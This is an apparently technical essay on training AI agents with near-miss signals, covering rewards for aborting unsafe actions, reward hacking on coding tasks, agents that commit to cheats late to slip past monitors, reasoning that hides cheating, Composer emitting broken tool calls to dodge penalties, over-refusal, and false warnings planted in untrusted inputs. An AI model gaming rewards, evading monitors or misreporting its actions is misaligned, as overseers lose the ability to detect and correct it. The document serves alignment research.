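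## Whether to penalise or reward an agent that stops itself

In an abort, the agent starts an unsafe action and then safely stops itself. Penalising aborts gives the agent less reason to stop, but rewarding them gives it more reason to start unsafe actions. Aborts are the hardest near misses to score because a single number for the whole event cannot both discourage the start and encourage the stop.

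### The payoffs of starting, stopping and finishing

Suppose the coding agent cannot repair the deployment without entering the live system. It starts the unsafe act by loading the production key into its working environment and finishes it by logging in. Logging in gets the service running, for which the agent receives a reward of 1. A monitor detects 15% of unauthorised logins, and each detection subtracts 10 from the reward. The expected reward for logging in is therefore 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5. An agent that clears the key and asks the user gets 0, and so does an agent that never loads it.

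| Run | No term for stopping | Penalty of 0.8 for stopping | Bonus of 0.3 for stopping | Charge of 0.8 for starting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts, then stops | 0 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Starts and finishes | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

With the penalty for stopping, an agent that has already loaded the key loses less by logging in than by stopping. Never starting still scores best, but an agent that discovers the danger halfway through no longer has that option. In 97 of the 263 task pairs in *AgentAbstain*, the agent can discover the reason to stop only by using its tools.

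The bonus, by contrast, encourages the agent to start dangerous actions so that it can stop them. Loading the key and then clearing it scores best, so the agent gains by doing this even on tasks where it would otherwise have left the key alone. These runs all end safely, and the log fills with examples of apparent restraint.

Penalising the agent for starting, whether or not it then stops, ranks the outcomes correctly. Never starting scores highest, followed by stopping and then finishing. Stopping still scores 0.5 more than finishing, as before, because the agent has already received the 0.8 penalty when it decides whether to continue.

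More generally, the order is right whenever

value of finishing < payment for stopping < charge for starting

where the value of finishing leaves out the charge, and a penalty counts as a negative payment. A penalty of 0.2 for stopping would also satisfy this in the example, even with no charge for starting, but only while the monitor detects more than 12% of logins.

The charge for starting can still deter the agent when detection is weaker. If the monitor detects only 5% of logins, finishing scores +0.5 without the charge and −0.3 with it, so never starting, which scores 0, is still best. But an agent that has already started now does better to finish (−0.3) than to stop (−0.8). Returning 0.6 of the 0.8 charge to an agent that stops would fix this by raising the score for stopping to −0.2. Potential-based shaping returns the whole charge, so starting and then stopping scores the same as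 never starting.

These figures are averages, and GRPO can reinforce a behaviour that lowers the average score. Suppose seven runs in a group of eight stop and score 0, and one finishes. That run scores 1 if the monitor misses the login and −9 if it detects it. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the run's advantage is +2.6 in the first case and −2.6 in the second, however large the penalty. The monitor misses 85% of logins, so training makes finishing more likely on average, even though finishing scores −0.5 on average. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses this method and notes that the division shifts the point at which a behaviour becomes worthwhile.

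### What a charge for starting requires

To penalise a start, the developer must be able to detect it. If the log records only half the times the agent loads the key, a penalty of 0.8 averages 0.4 per load, and the agent has a reason to load the key in ways the log misses. The problem is worse when the agent drafts a login command in its reasoning and then drops it, because only the reasoning records it. Penalising such drafts would risk the concealment seen in OpenAI's experiment with a monitor in the reward. It seems better to penalise only starts that leave a trace outside the agent's own text.

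The step that counts as starting a violation must also be one that legitimate work never requires. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 1 by repairing a deployment honestly, but has to open a file that contains the key. If opening the file carries a penalty of 0.8, the repair is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 80%. It is better to penalise loading the key into the working environment, because an agent without permission to use the key has no legitimate reason to load it.

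### Payments for stopping in question answering

Most experiments that reward a model for stopping concern question answering, where the model stops by answering "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone discourages this answer, because a guess is sometimes rewarded and declining never is. It cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which training models to reason made them an average of 24% worse at abstaining.

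Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" works, but the result is very sensitive to the size of the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. With a reward of −0.5 for "I don't know", the model gave that answer 3% of the time and was right on 39% of questions. At −0.25 it declined 21% of the time and was still right on 39%. At 0 it declined 73% of the time and was right on only 13%. A developer who had tried only −0.5 and 0 would have concluded that the method fails. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses this sensitivity to control how often a model stops mid-answer, by changing the fixed reward for stopping.

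A fixed reward for declining also fixes the chance of success below which declining is worthwhile. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold is 50% when a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0. It instead varies the reward for declining by question, from −1 if every attempt succeeds to +1 if every attempt fails. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) similarly starts with a reward of one minus the estimated chance of success, then adjusts it when a batch contains too many or too few refusals.

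Both formulas strengthen the incentive on very easy and very hard questions but, apart from that adjustment, still break even at 50%. Unsafe actions need a different threshold. If success scores 1 and harm scores −10, the agent should stop when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Training can also get stuck. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) notes that several research groups have run into an "abstention trap" and vanishing learning signals. In GRPO, this can happen once the model declines a task in all eight runs, because identical scores provide no signal for learning to try again.

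#### Justified stops that spread to other tasks

An obvious safeguard is to reward only stops that a program can verify, such as a report that a permission is missing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a related rule in coding experiments where models judged whether a Python function was correct. Answering "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed, while answering "correct" earned a smaller reward b without any check. If p is the chance that a model's counterexample is valid, models should keep reporting bugs honestly when p × r is greater than b. Across seven test conditions, including one on abstention in school mathematics, honesty had not collapsed at the end of any run above this threshold.

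Setting the reward far above the threshold caused a different failure. When p × r was three times b, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. At twice b, they did so about as often as before training. Answering "buggy" was never the better-rewarded choice on a correct program, since such a program has no valid counterexample. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the errors to spillover, in which updates on buggy programs also raise the probability of answering "buggy" on other programs. A large bonus for justified aborts could likewise teach an agent to abort when it should carry on, even if unjustified aborts never receive the bonus.

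#### Rewarding a recovery without rewarding the mistake

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) faced a problem similar to the staged start in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. Their model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges that argument and gives a final answer. A correct final answer normally earns 1, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the counterargument were wrong. On its own, this bonus would encourage the model to start with a mistake.

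The rest of the reward removes the gain from starting wrong. A model that starts right and stays right gets 1 for its first answer, 1 for keeping it, and 0.4 for a correct verdict on the counterargument, or 2.4 in total. A model that starts wrong and recovers gets at most 2 for recovering and 0.4 for the verdict, which is also 2.4. Since recovery can fail, starting wrong is worse on average. The reward also subtracts 0.5 whenever the model changes a correct first answer to a wrong final one. Abbasloo and Cheng report that training on the final answer alone increasingly led models to discard a correct answer and then recover it. The equivalent rule for aborts is that the credit for stopping should not exceed the penalty for starting.

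### Two cases from Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on how real users respond to it. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways Composer learned to avoid a bad score by not doing the work.

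In the first case, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit a broken tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never brought a negative reward. Since discarded examples cannot reinforce a broken call directly, training probably favoured broken calls by making ordinary attempts at hard tasks less likely each time they failed. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

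This is direct evidence against discarding near-miss runs from training. If the developer drops every run in which a guard blocked a login, an agent that cannot repair the deployment can avoid a low score by attempting a login that the guard will block.

The second case is closer to an abort. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour. Jackson and colleagues do not give the new formula.

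Both rewards measured the quality of Composer's work, so neither case shows how a model responds to a safety penalty. They do show that a model in production will find an unpenalised way to avoid a penalty. Penalising harm but not stopping creates the same kind of way out, and probably a stronger incentive to use it, since harm usually carries a larger penalty than a bad edit. Cursor's users wanted their code edited, so it quickly became clear when Composer was asking too many questions. A safety team may not get that feedback, because an agent that stages a dangerous start and then stops gives nobody a reason to complain.

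### Whether stated caution predicts safe action

An agent's words about danger are a poor guide to what it does. This weakens the case for rewarding hesitation, which a developer might prefer because it seems to come before any unsafe start. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from each of 328 simulated runs in which an agent had acted riskily. The knowledge test summarised the situation and asked whether the action was risky. The identification test showed the model the actual run and asked the same question. The execution test placed the model in the run just before the risky action and let it continue.

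All the models passed the knowledge test more than 98% of the time. They passed the identification test in 60% to 88% of cases and the execution test in only 5% to 26%.

The design exaggerates the gap somewhat. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have had a perfect score on the first two tests. The execution cases came from runs in which agents had already gone wrong, and a pass required the highest safety score. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. Even so, a difference of more than 70 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

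Tang and colleagues also used the same models as outside checkers that criticised each proposed action. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pass rate on the execution test rose from 18% to 80%, compared with 55% when the agent only received safety instructions. The models could apply their knowledge when checking an action, which supports using a guard more than it supports treating an agent's own doubts as a safety signal.

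More recent work finds a similar gap with refusals. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest figure because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, not because it chose its actions more carefully. Every call it made on those requests was unsafe.

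Training a model's wording does not reliably train its actions either. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) fine-tuned models on written refusals. In three cases, the refusals carried over to tool calls without disrupting the harmless behaviour the researchers tested. Two other models, Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, also stopped calling the tool on harmless requests. A reward for hesitant wording could therefore produce an agent that is cautious only in what it writes, or one that is unwilling to act at all.

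#### Scoring the words and the action separately

AgentAbstain checks an agent's actions as well as its words. Each of its 263 pairs has one task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one where it should stop, for instance because two records contradict each other. A program checks the log for the critical action, and a judge model decides whether the final message refuses or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and random behaviour gets at most 25% right.

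The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and stopped correctly on 59.1% of the others. The runs in which they should have stopped divide as follows:

| | Message refuses or asks | Message does neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical action withheld | 59.9% | 17.8% |
| Critical action taken | 2.6% | 19.7% |

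About half of the tasks ask only for information and contain no critical action, so the grouping of those runs depends only on the judge's verdict. Rewarding refusals in the final message would also reward the 2.6% of runs (115) in which the agent acted and then claimed to have held back. Rewarding withheld actions would also reward the 17.8% in which the agent never told the user that anything was wrong. For training, only runs in the top-left cell, where the agent both withheld the action and refused in its final message, should count as stops.

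Some of the failures were near misses only by luck. Three models wrongly tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, and only an insufficient balance in the simulation prevented it. In tasks where the reason to stop appeared during the run, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information, so failing to notice the problem was often not the cause.

#### False warnings

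Rewarding caution has another cost, because other people can trigger it. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, took AgentAbstain tasks that the agent should complete and planted a made-up compliance warning in material from an untrusted source. The official records still permitted the action. The study counted how often an agent that passed the clean version of a task failed the version with the false warning, over 51 pairs:

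| Model | Original instructions | Instructions to put caution first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the hardest model to fool under its original instructions, but it became the easiest when told to be cautious. It passed clean tasks 96% of the time under both sets of instructions, so testing only on those tasks would not have revealed the weakness.

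In a small test with seven document tasks, Xiao described the same real legal restriction either as a warning or as plain facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro always held back when given the warning and never when given only the facts. That difference disappeared for the model in a second set of tasks about publishing, so it may depend on the setting. But an agent that responds to warning words instead of evidence would sometimes stop when it didn't need to and sometimes continue when it should have stopped.

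Agents completed more tasks when they were told to check a warning against official records and shown which sources were trustworthy. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, completion rose from 13% under the cautious instructions to 100% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. These experiments changed the instructions, not the reward, so they are indirect evidence about training. Still, they give developers a reason to credit a stop only if the agent first checked whether the danger was real.

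### Penalties that depend on the task

A flat charge can also discourage actions that a task needs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, study agents that use search and programming tools even for trivial questions. They argue that a uniform penalty on tool calls suppresses useful calls on hard questions along with the wasteful ones. Their method, EAPO, runs each question 16 times, with tools disabled in at least two of the runs, and multiplies the reward of each run by

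d + (1 − d) × exp(−β(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of runs that failed, c is the number of tool calls in the run, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct run, and β sets how strong the penalty is. With β at 1, a correct run with one unnecessary call keeps 45% of its reward if 14 of the 16 runs were correct, but 92% if only two were.

EAPO improved average performance by 7% to 10% over plain GRPO on three models and reduced tool calls by 18% to 25%. Very strong penalties lowered accuracy, which supports the argument about useful calls, but the experiments did not compare EAPO with a method that uses a uniform penalty.

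EAPO's formula suits legitimate steps, such as reading a configuration file, that a developer wants to allow but not in excess. It would be a mistake to apply it to forbidden steps, because the penalty nearly vanishes on the hardest tasks, where the incentive to take them is strongest.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave no reward for stopping in *BENCH2ROBUST*. They trained customer-service agents on tasks with failing tools. In some tasks retrying would work, in others the agent had to switch to another tool, and in the rest nothing the agent could try would work, so the right response was to hand the customer over to a person. They left out a reward for handing over because it could encourage agents to give up early on tasks they could solve.

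The share of runs that ended in a hand-over rose from 23.7% before training included impossible tasks to 33.3% afterwards. But the later phases made 10% to 25% of tasks impossible, so a rise of about ten points need not mean that the agent had become better at recognising them. During training, the agent also had instructions to hand over only after trying the alternatives. The researchers therefore treat the figure as a diagnostic and do not claim that the agent learned to stop from the reward. Giving no reward for stopping avoids encouraging needless stops, but it leaves open whether an agent can learn to make justified ones without a reward.

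Agents may not need much reward for stopping if they have a good way to do it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) summarises two studies of agents that could cheat on faulty coding tasks. In ImpossibleBench, where tests conflict with the specification, telling GPT-5 to stop and report the conflict cut cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in full code repositories. Letting it ask for a person cut cheating on the repository tasks to 9%. In the other study, by Gomez, eight models cheated in 23.6% of runs at first, 15.0% with a formal way to report problems, 9.7% with a written policy against cheating and 5.3% with both. With both in place, none of the agents that reported a problem also cheated, and 99.4% of their reports were accurate.

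Neither intervention changed the reward, so agents had no incentive to begin a wrong action just to stop it. Both are sensible to try before rewarding agents for stopping. It is uncertain whether the effect would last through further training, because rewarding only finished tasks would favour agents that ignore the option to stop.

MOSAIC compares whole runs in pairs, so it doesn't need a fixed score for an abort. However, the judge's instructions must then specify whether a run in which the agent starts an action and stops ranks below one in which it never starts.

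### An experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment has trained the same agent under each of these rewards and compared how often it starts, stops and finishes, but the materials for one exist. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems from ImpossibleBench in which one expected value in the visible tests was wrong. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that special-cases them, and told agents to write ABORT and explain why if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could either abort or submit a correct solution that failed the faulty test.

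For training, each faulty problem would need a matching version with correct tests, as in AgentAbstain, so that an agent could not do well by always stopping. The agent starts cheating when it saves an edit that alters a test or hard-codes the wrong value. It stops if it removes the edit and reports the fault, and it completes the cheat if it submits the edit. The saved versions of the files show all of this, without anyone reading the agent's reasoning.

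The developer would train copies of one model with the four rewards in the payoff table, plus a fifth that subtracts 0.8 when the agent starts a cheat and adds back 0.6 if it stops. The monitor that feeds the reward would detect 15% of submitted cheats in one set of runs and 5% in another. A second checker, which never affects the reward, would examine every saved version of the model and record what it actually did. Each reward would need several training runs of at least 100 steps, because Bottman and Oblomkov saw honesty fall steeply early in some runs and then recover. The developer would also need to run the comparison both with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

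The payoffs lead to testable predictions. The bonus for stopping should make the agent start cheating more often on faulty problems, and the penalty for stopping should make it finish a larger share of the cheats it starts. The charge for starting should make the agent start cheating less often without lowering its success on the sound twins of those problems. With 5% detection, the charge should also make agents that do start more likely to finish, unless they get the partial refund. If the agent starts cheating in 5% of runs when the reward has no term for stopping, detecting a rise to 8% takes about 1,060 test runs for each reward.

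If the bonus increased correct stops without increasing starts, there would be much less reason to worry that agents stage starts to earn it, and rewarding aborts would be reasonable. If the penalty for starting made agents abandon the sound versions of the paired tasks, the developer would have to narrow the definition of a start or leave aborts out of the reward.

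## Whether a falling near-miss count means safer behaviour

Training an agent on near misses usually reduces the number logged. The other main dispute is whether the agent has also become safer. The developer chose the signal because it predicted harm before training, but training can change how well the signal predicts harm as well as how the agent behaves.

Suppose that in a test environment with working dummy keys, the deployment agent enters a simulated live system without permission in 10% of runs, and the near-miss log flags nine out of ten of those runs. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 9% of all runs. After training, it flags 1%. If the log still catches nine in ten, unauthorised entries have fallen to about 1.1%. But the entries may also have stayed at 10% while the log now catches only one in ten. In general,

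share of runs flagged = h × s + (1 − h) × f

where h is the share of runs that end in harm, s is the share of harmful runs that the signal flags, and f is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Training can lower the count by lowering any of the three, but the agent is safer only if h has fallen.

### The same score from very different models

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. Each problem had one visible test, which alone determined the reward, and two hidden tests. The main way to cheat was to write a program that returned the answer the visible test expected. A run counted as cheating if its program passed the visible test and failed a hidden one.

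The precursor was early commitment to an answer. A model that is going to copy the expected answer can settle on it immediately, whereas a general solution usually takes some working out. Zhou and Tao measured commitment in three steps:

1. Cut off the model's reasoning after a set fraction, such as the first quarter.
2. Have a frozen copy of the model write a final program from there, four times.
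3. Calculate how often these programs match the one that the model eventually wrote.

One monitor, Cut, did this only at the 25% point. Another, SCL, did it at five points between 10% and 90% and took a weighted average. With either monitor, a run lost reward if it committed earlier than the average of its group of eight.

Zhou and Tao first screened the monitors offline on 256 runs from late in an unmonitored training run, half of them cheating and half honest. SCL had an AUROC of 0.75 and Cut 0.73, so each gave a cheating run a higher score than an honest one about three times in four. A third monitor, a probe that reads the model's internal activations, reached 0.78. A language model used as a judge scored 0.51, little better than guessing, and they did not train against it.

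They then trained three models with each monitor that had passed. The table gives the results for the two commitment monitors after 120 steps, and for the unmonitored run. Cheating "took over" when fewer than 10% of programs passed the hidden tests for five steps in a row.

| Run | Cheating took over at step | Median score | Cheated | Passed all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 54 | 1 | 98.4% | 0.0% |
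| SCL, run 1 | never | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| SCL, run 2 | 40 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| SCL, run 3 | 96 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| Cut, run 1 | 54 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Cut, run 2 | never | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Cut, run 3 | never | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was zero in all six monitored runs, although three of the models cheated 9% to 16% of the time and the other three 88% to 94%. The mean scores were also a poor guide. Under Cut, the heavily cheating model had a mean of 0.02 and the other two had 0.13 and 0.15, so a developer who chose the model with the lowest mean would have released the one that cheated most.

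In the heavily cheating runs, the model kept cheating but settled on its answer later, after the window of reasoning in which the monitor would have caught this precursor. The penalty made this easy because it compared each run only with others in its group, so it always favoured later commitment, whether or not the code was honest. Any near-miss definition with a window has a similar weakness. For example, a rule that logs a login only if it comes within five calls of reading a key would miss a login made after that.

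The score was also tied to one form of cheating, copying the visible test's answer. It required programs to match exactly, apart from spacing, and a short copied answer is much easier to reproduce exactly than a longer honest program. In the third SCL run, 86 of the 113 cheating programs did not simply copy the visible test's answer, and Zhou and Tao could not say what those programs did instead.

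The runs within each monitor differed only in their random seed. Three seeds are enough to show that the same score can accompany both outcomes, but too few to estimate how often each occurs. The penalties may have reduced cheating, since all four runs without a working penalty (the unmonitored one and the three with the probe) ended in heavy cheating, compared with three of the six penalised runs in the table. But if the penalties had no effect, all three milder runs would still fall in the penalised group by chance about one time in six. The milder runs might also have got worse with more training, since cheating took over in one of the others only at step 96.

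The probe failed for an unrelated reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it on readings taken at the end of the model's program, but the training software read it later, after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. At that position, the score stayed at about one in a billion throughout training, while all three models cheated at least 95% of the time. The score was already at its minimum when training began, so the models had not learned to evade the probe. A near-miss counter connected to the wrong log would also show almost no near misses, even if the model were behaving unsafely. Passing a few known examples of cheating through the live training code would have exposed the fault before training started.

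### Errors with a pattern

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on coding problems where it could cheat by overwriting the function that ran the tests. When they used a probe or a language model judge to penalise cheating, most runs still ended in cheating. They ran ten seeds per condition, which gives firmer evidence on how often monitors fail.

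They also built artificial monitors by taking the true verdicts and reversing some at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The model cannot learn to exploit random errors, but a real monitor makes the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, and training favours behaviour that triggers them.

In this experiment, a program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the figures in the paper imply a penalty of 3 when the monitor flags a run. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheating run earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and triggers a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earns 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If the false alarm rate stays the same, cheating earns more than an honest attempt once the monitor catches less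 than 75% of it. A monitor that deters cheating at the start of training can therefore stop deterring it if its detection rate falls.

The results also add to the evidence that monitors kept out of training can become less accurate. In three of the runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges from other companies that were not used in training lost 30% to 34%. These estimates are imprecise, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better instructions might have stayed more accurate. All the judges were language models given the same instructions, so they probably shared many weaknesses. A second detector that uses different evidence, such as the live system's access records, should be less vulnerable.

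A signal can become unreliable even if no monitor is used in training. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave models faulty rewards for their final outputs and put no pressure on their reasoning. Across three tasks and three models, the trained models cheated in 87% of runs on average, but a monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating runs. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, while the answer could be three times too long.

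Two of the three rewards directly contradicted the instructions, a cruder fault than most in real training. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about using hesitation as a near-miss signal. If using the production key is the quickest way to earn the task reward, the deployment agent could keep reasoning about the rule against using it and use it anyway.

### Process rewards that agents learned to collect

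Rewards for good working habits can go wrong in the same way as penalties for bad ones. In a 2026 student project at Stanford, a small controller with about 7,000 parameters directed a fixed coding model as it repaired faulty programs. At each step, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests or finishing. It earned 1 point for finishing with all visible tests passing and smaller amounts for careful work, such as 0.02 for running the tests after an edit. It lost 0.05 for finishing without testing.

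None of the five controllers trained with these extra terms solved any of the 29 held-out problems. Controllers trained without them solved 74%, or 78% with a small penalty for computation. Compared with the controllers that had only the computation penalty, those with the extra terms ran tests more often (31% of actions, up from 8%) and chose to finish less often (4%, down from 19%). Their average run was nearly 15 steps, up from about 5.

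The size of the bonuses helps explain this. A new test that exposed an existing bug earned 0.15 in total, so seven such tests earned more than repairing the program. The reward also had no penalty for making a passing test fail, so the controller could gain by breaking the program and then repairing it, a version of the flaw in the bicycle reward. The students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit, but the controllers still collapsed.

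The controllers in this project tested constantly, so a count of skipped checks would have looked excellent. Four of the five also solved 80% to 90% of the held-out problems early in training, then fell to zero. A developer who measured behaviour only at the early stage would have approved them. The controllers were tiny and the benchmark was small, so their complete collapse does not predict how large models will behave.

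Similar behaviour has appeared in much larger agents. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They rewarded each stage of the work as well as the final result, and the stage rewards depended partly on a language model judge. Some stages required repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, and an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. An agent penalised for skipping checks might similarly run them and ignore the results.

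Their defence was a set of simple programs that recognise repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar habits. The programs penalise each offending step and never give a bonus, so the agent cannot accumulate reward by appearing well behaved. In a 30-step comparison on a standard set of software repairs, the smaller model solved 56.0% with this penalty and 49.4% without it. Repeated commands almost disappeared with the penalty, but rose by 66.8% compared with the untrained model when it was left out.

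That disappearance is weak evidence by itself, because Wang and colleagues counted repeated commands with the same programs they used in training. The higher success rate is better evidence that the penalty helped, because those programs weren't used to measure it. The result also qualifies the Stanford one, since even the agent that collected reward for ritual retries improved on the untrained model's 44.0% success rate.

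*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the split between process and outcome more directly. It reports on a model trained to write critiques and rewarded when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Safer strategies that the agent never tries

In these cases the agent learned to collect a faulty reward, but training can also settle on an unsafe strategy because the agent never tries a safer one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted small grid worlds into text and used GRPO to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In two of the worlds, each run had a visible reward used for training and a hidden score that measured what the designer wanted.

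In one of these worlds, the shortest path to the goal crosses a tile that the visible reward penalises only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score deducts the penalty whether or not one is present. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, with no gap between them, but a gap opened during training. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, although the researchers ran out of budget and had to stop that run early. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10.

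In the other world, a boat earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction around a track. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow, which earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned more, about 50 on both measures, but the models found the back-and-forth strategy first.

GiGPO, which scores individual steps, led to the same unsafe route past the supervisor's tile. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed that result, and a longer record of past moves did not help. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to the models' initial competence, which takes them straight to the nearest reward. The group contained no safe run for GRPO to reinforce.

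Training did improve performance at every model size in a world where the agent has to cope with a changed layout. The visible reward in that world was also the measure of safety. The same was true in another world, but there most models learned to walk into water, which ended the run and so avoided losing a point for each further step. A near-miss count per run can also fall because the runs are shorter and leave less time for near misses. Dividing the count by the number of times the agent had a key within reach would correct for this.

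### When training on a signal has worked

Some of the conditions that separate good results from bad are known. Zhou and Tao adapted their environment from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), which trained models under many combinations of settings. According to Zhou and Tao, the outcome depended jointly on the strength of the detector, the size of the penalty and the strength of the regularisation, which discourages the model from moving away from the original. Weak regularisation often led to cheating and evasion of the probe. Training produced honest models when both the regularisation and the penalty were strong enough.

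Zhou and Tao ran all their own models with weak regularisation, so their results come from conditions where trouble was likely. Regularisation alone is not enough, though. Wong and colleagues also used it, and their models still learned to evade the monitors.

It also matters whether the signal opposes the task reward. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) study this question for rewards on a model's reasoning. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, they distinguish rewards that are aligned with the outcome reward, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. When the two conflict, the model can learn to stop discussing the unwanted behaviour but continue it. OpenAI saw a similar result when it included a monitor in the reward.

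The same distinction is useful for near misses. Looking up the target system before a deployment helps the deployment agent succeed, so a penalty for skipping that check is aligned with the task. A requirement to ask before clearing an old build folder may have no effect on success, in which case it is orthogonal. A penalty for using the production key conflicts with the task whenever the key is the easiest way to get the service running. A developer can look for conflict before training by comparing success rates in runs with and without the near miss. If the agent repairs the service in 60% of runs where it attempts the login and 40% of runs where it doesn't, the task reward favours the near miss, and the penalty has to counteract that.

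Better monitor design can also change the result. Wong and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a stronger judge. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, these changes reduced such agreement by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the original judge did not reduce invented facts, but the improved judge eliminated the excess. An improved probe reduced the excess by only 9 points.

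Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run on hard coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easiest set, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often and training could reinforce them. This is a reason to start the deployment agent on faults it can often repair without the key.

Wong and colleagues found that heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but, when probes were used, were also associated with more evasion. Under the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged runs instead of penalising them prevented the model's internal activations from shifting away from the probe, though some runs still ended in cheating. Discarding brought no benefit when judges were used. This partly answers whether dropping near-miss runs works better than penalising them.

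#### Restoring a signal after training

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, repaired models whose reasoning had stopped being informative. Their method samples several pieces of reasoning z₁, …, zₙ for the same prompt x, each followed by an output. The reward for reasoning zᵢ with output oᵢ is

rᵢ = (1 ÷ length of oᵢ) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all k)]

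A piece of reasoning scores well if it makes the output that followed it much more likely than the other pieces of reasoning do. Generic reasoning that could precede any output scores about zero. Another term limits changes in how the model gets from a given piece of reasoning to an output, which discourages it from developing a private code. The method uses no monitor verdicts or labels for bad behaviour, so the model has no particular monitor to evade.

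They applied it to a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems and hide this from a monitor. The results after repair are averages over five seeds:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Solved honestly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating runs that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other runs that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

With these figures, the formula at the start of the section shows that the monitor flagged about 1.6% of all runs before the repair and 12.8% afterwards. The alarm count rose eightfold even though cheating fell by more than two thirds. A developer who judged the model by its alarm count would have rejected a large improvement.

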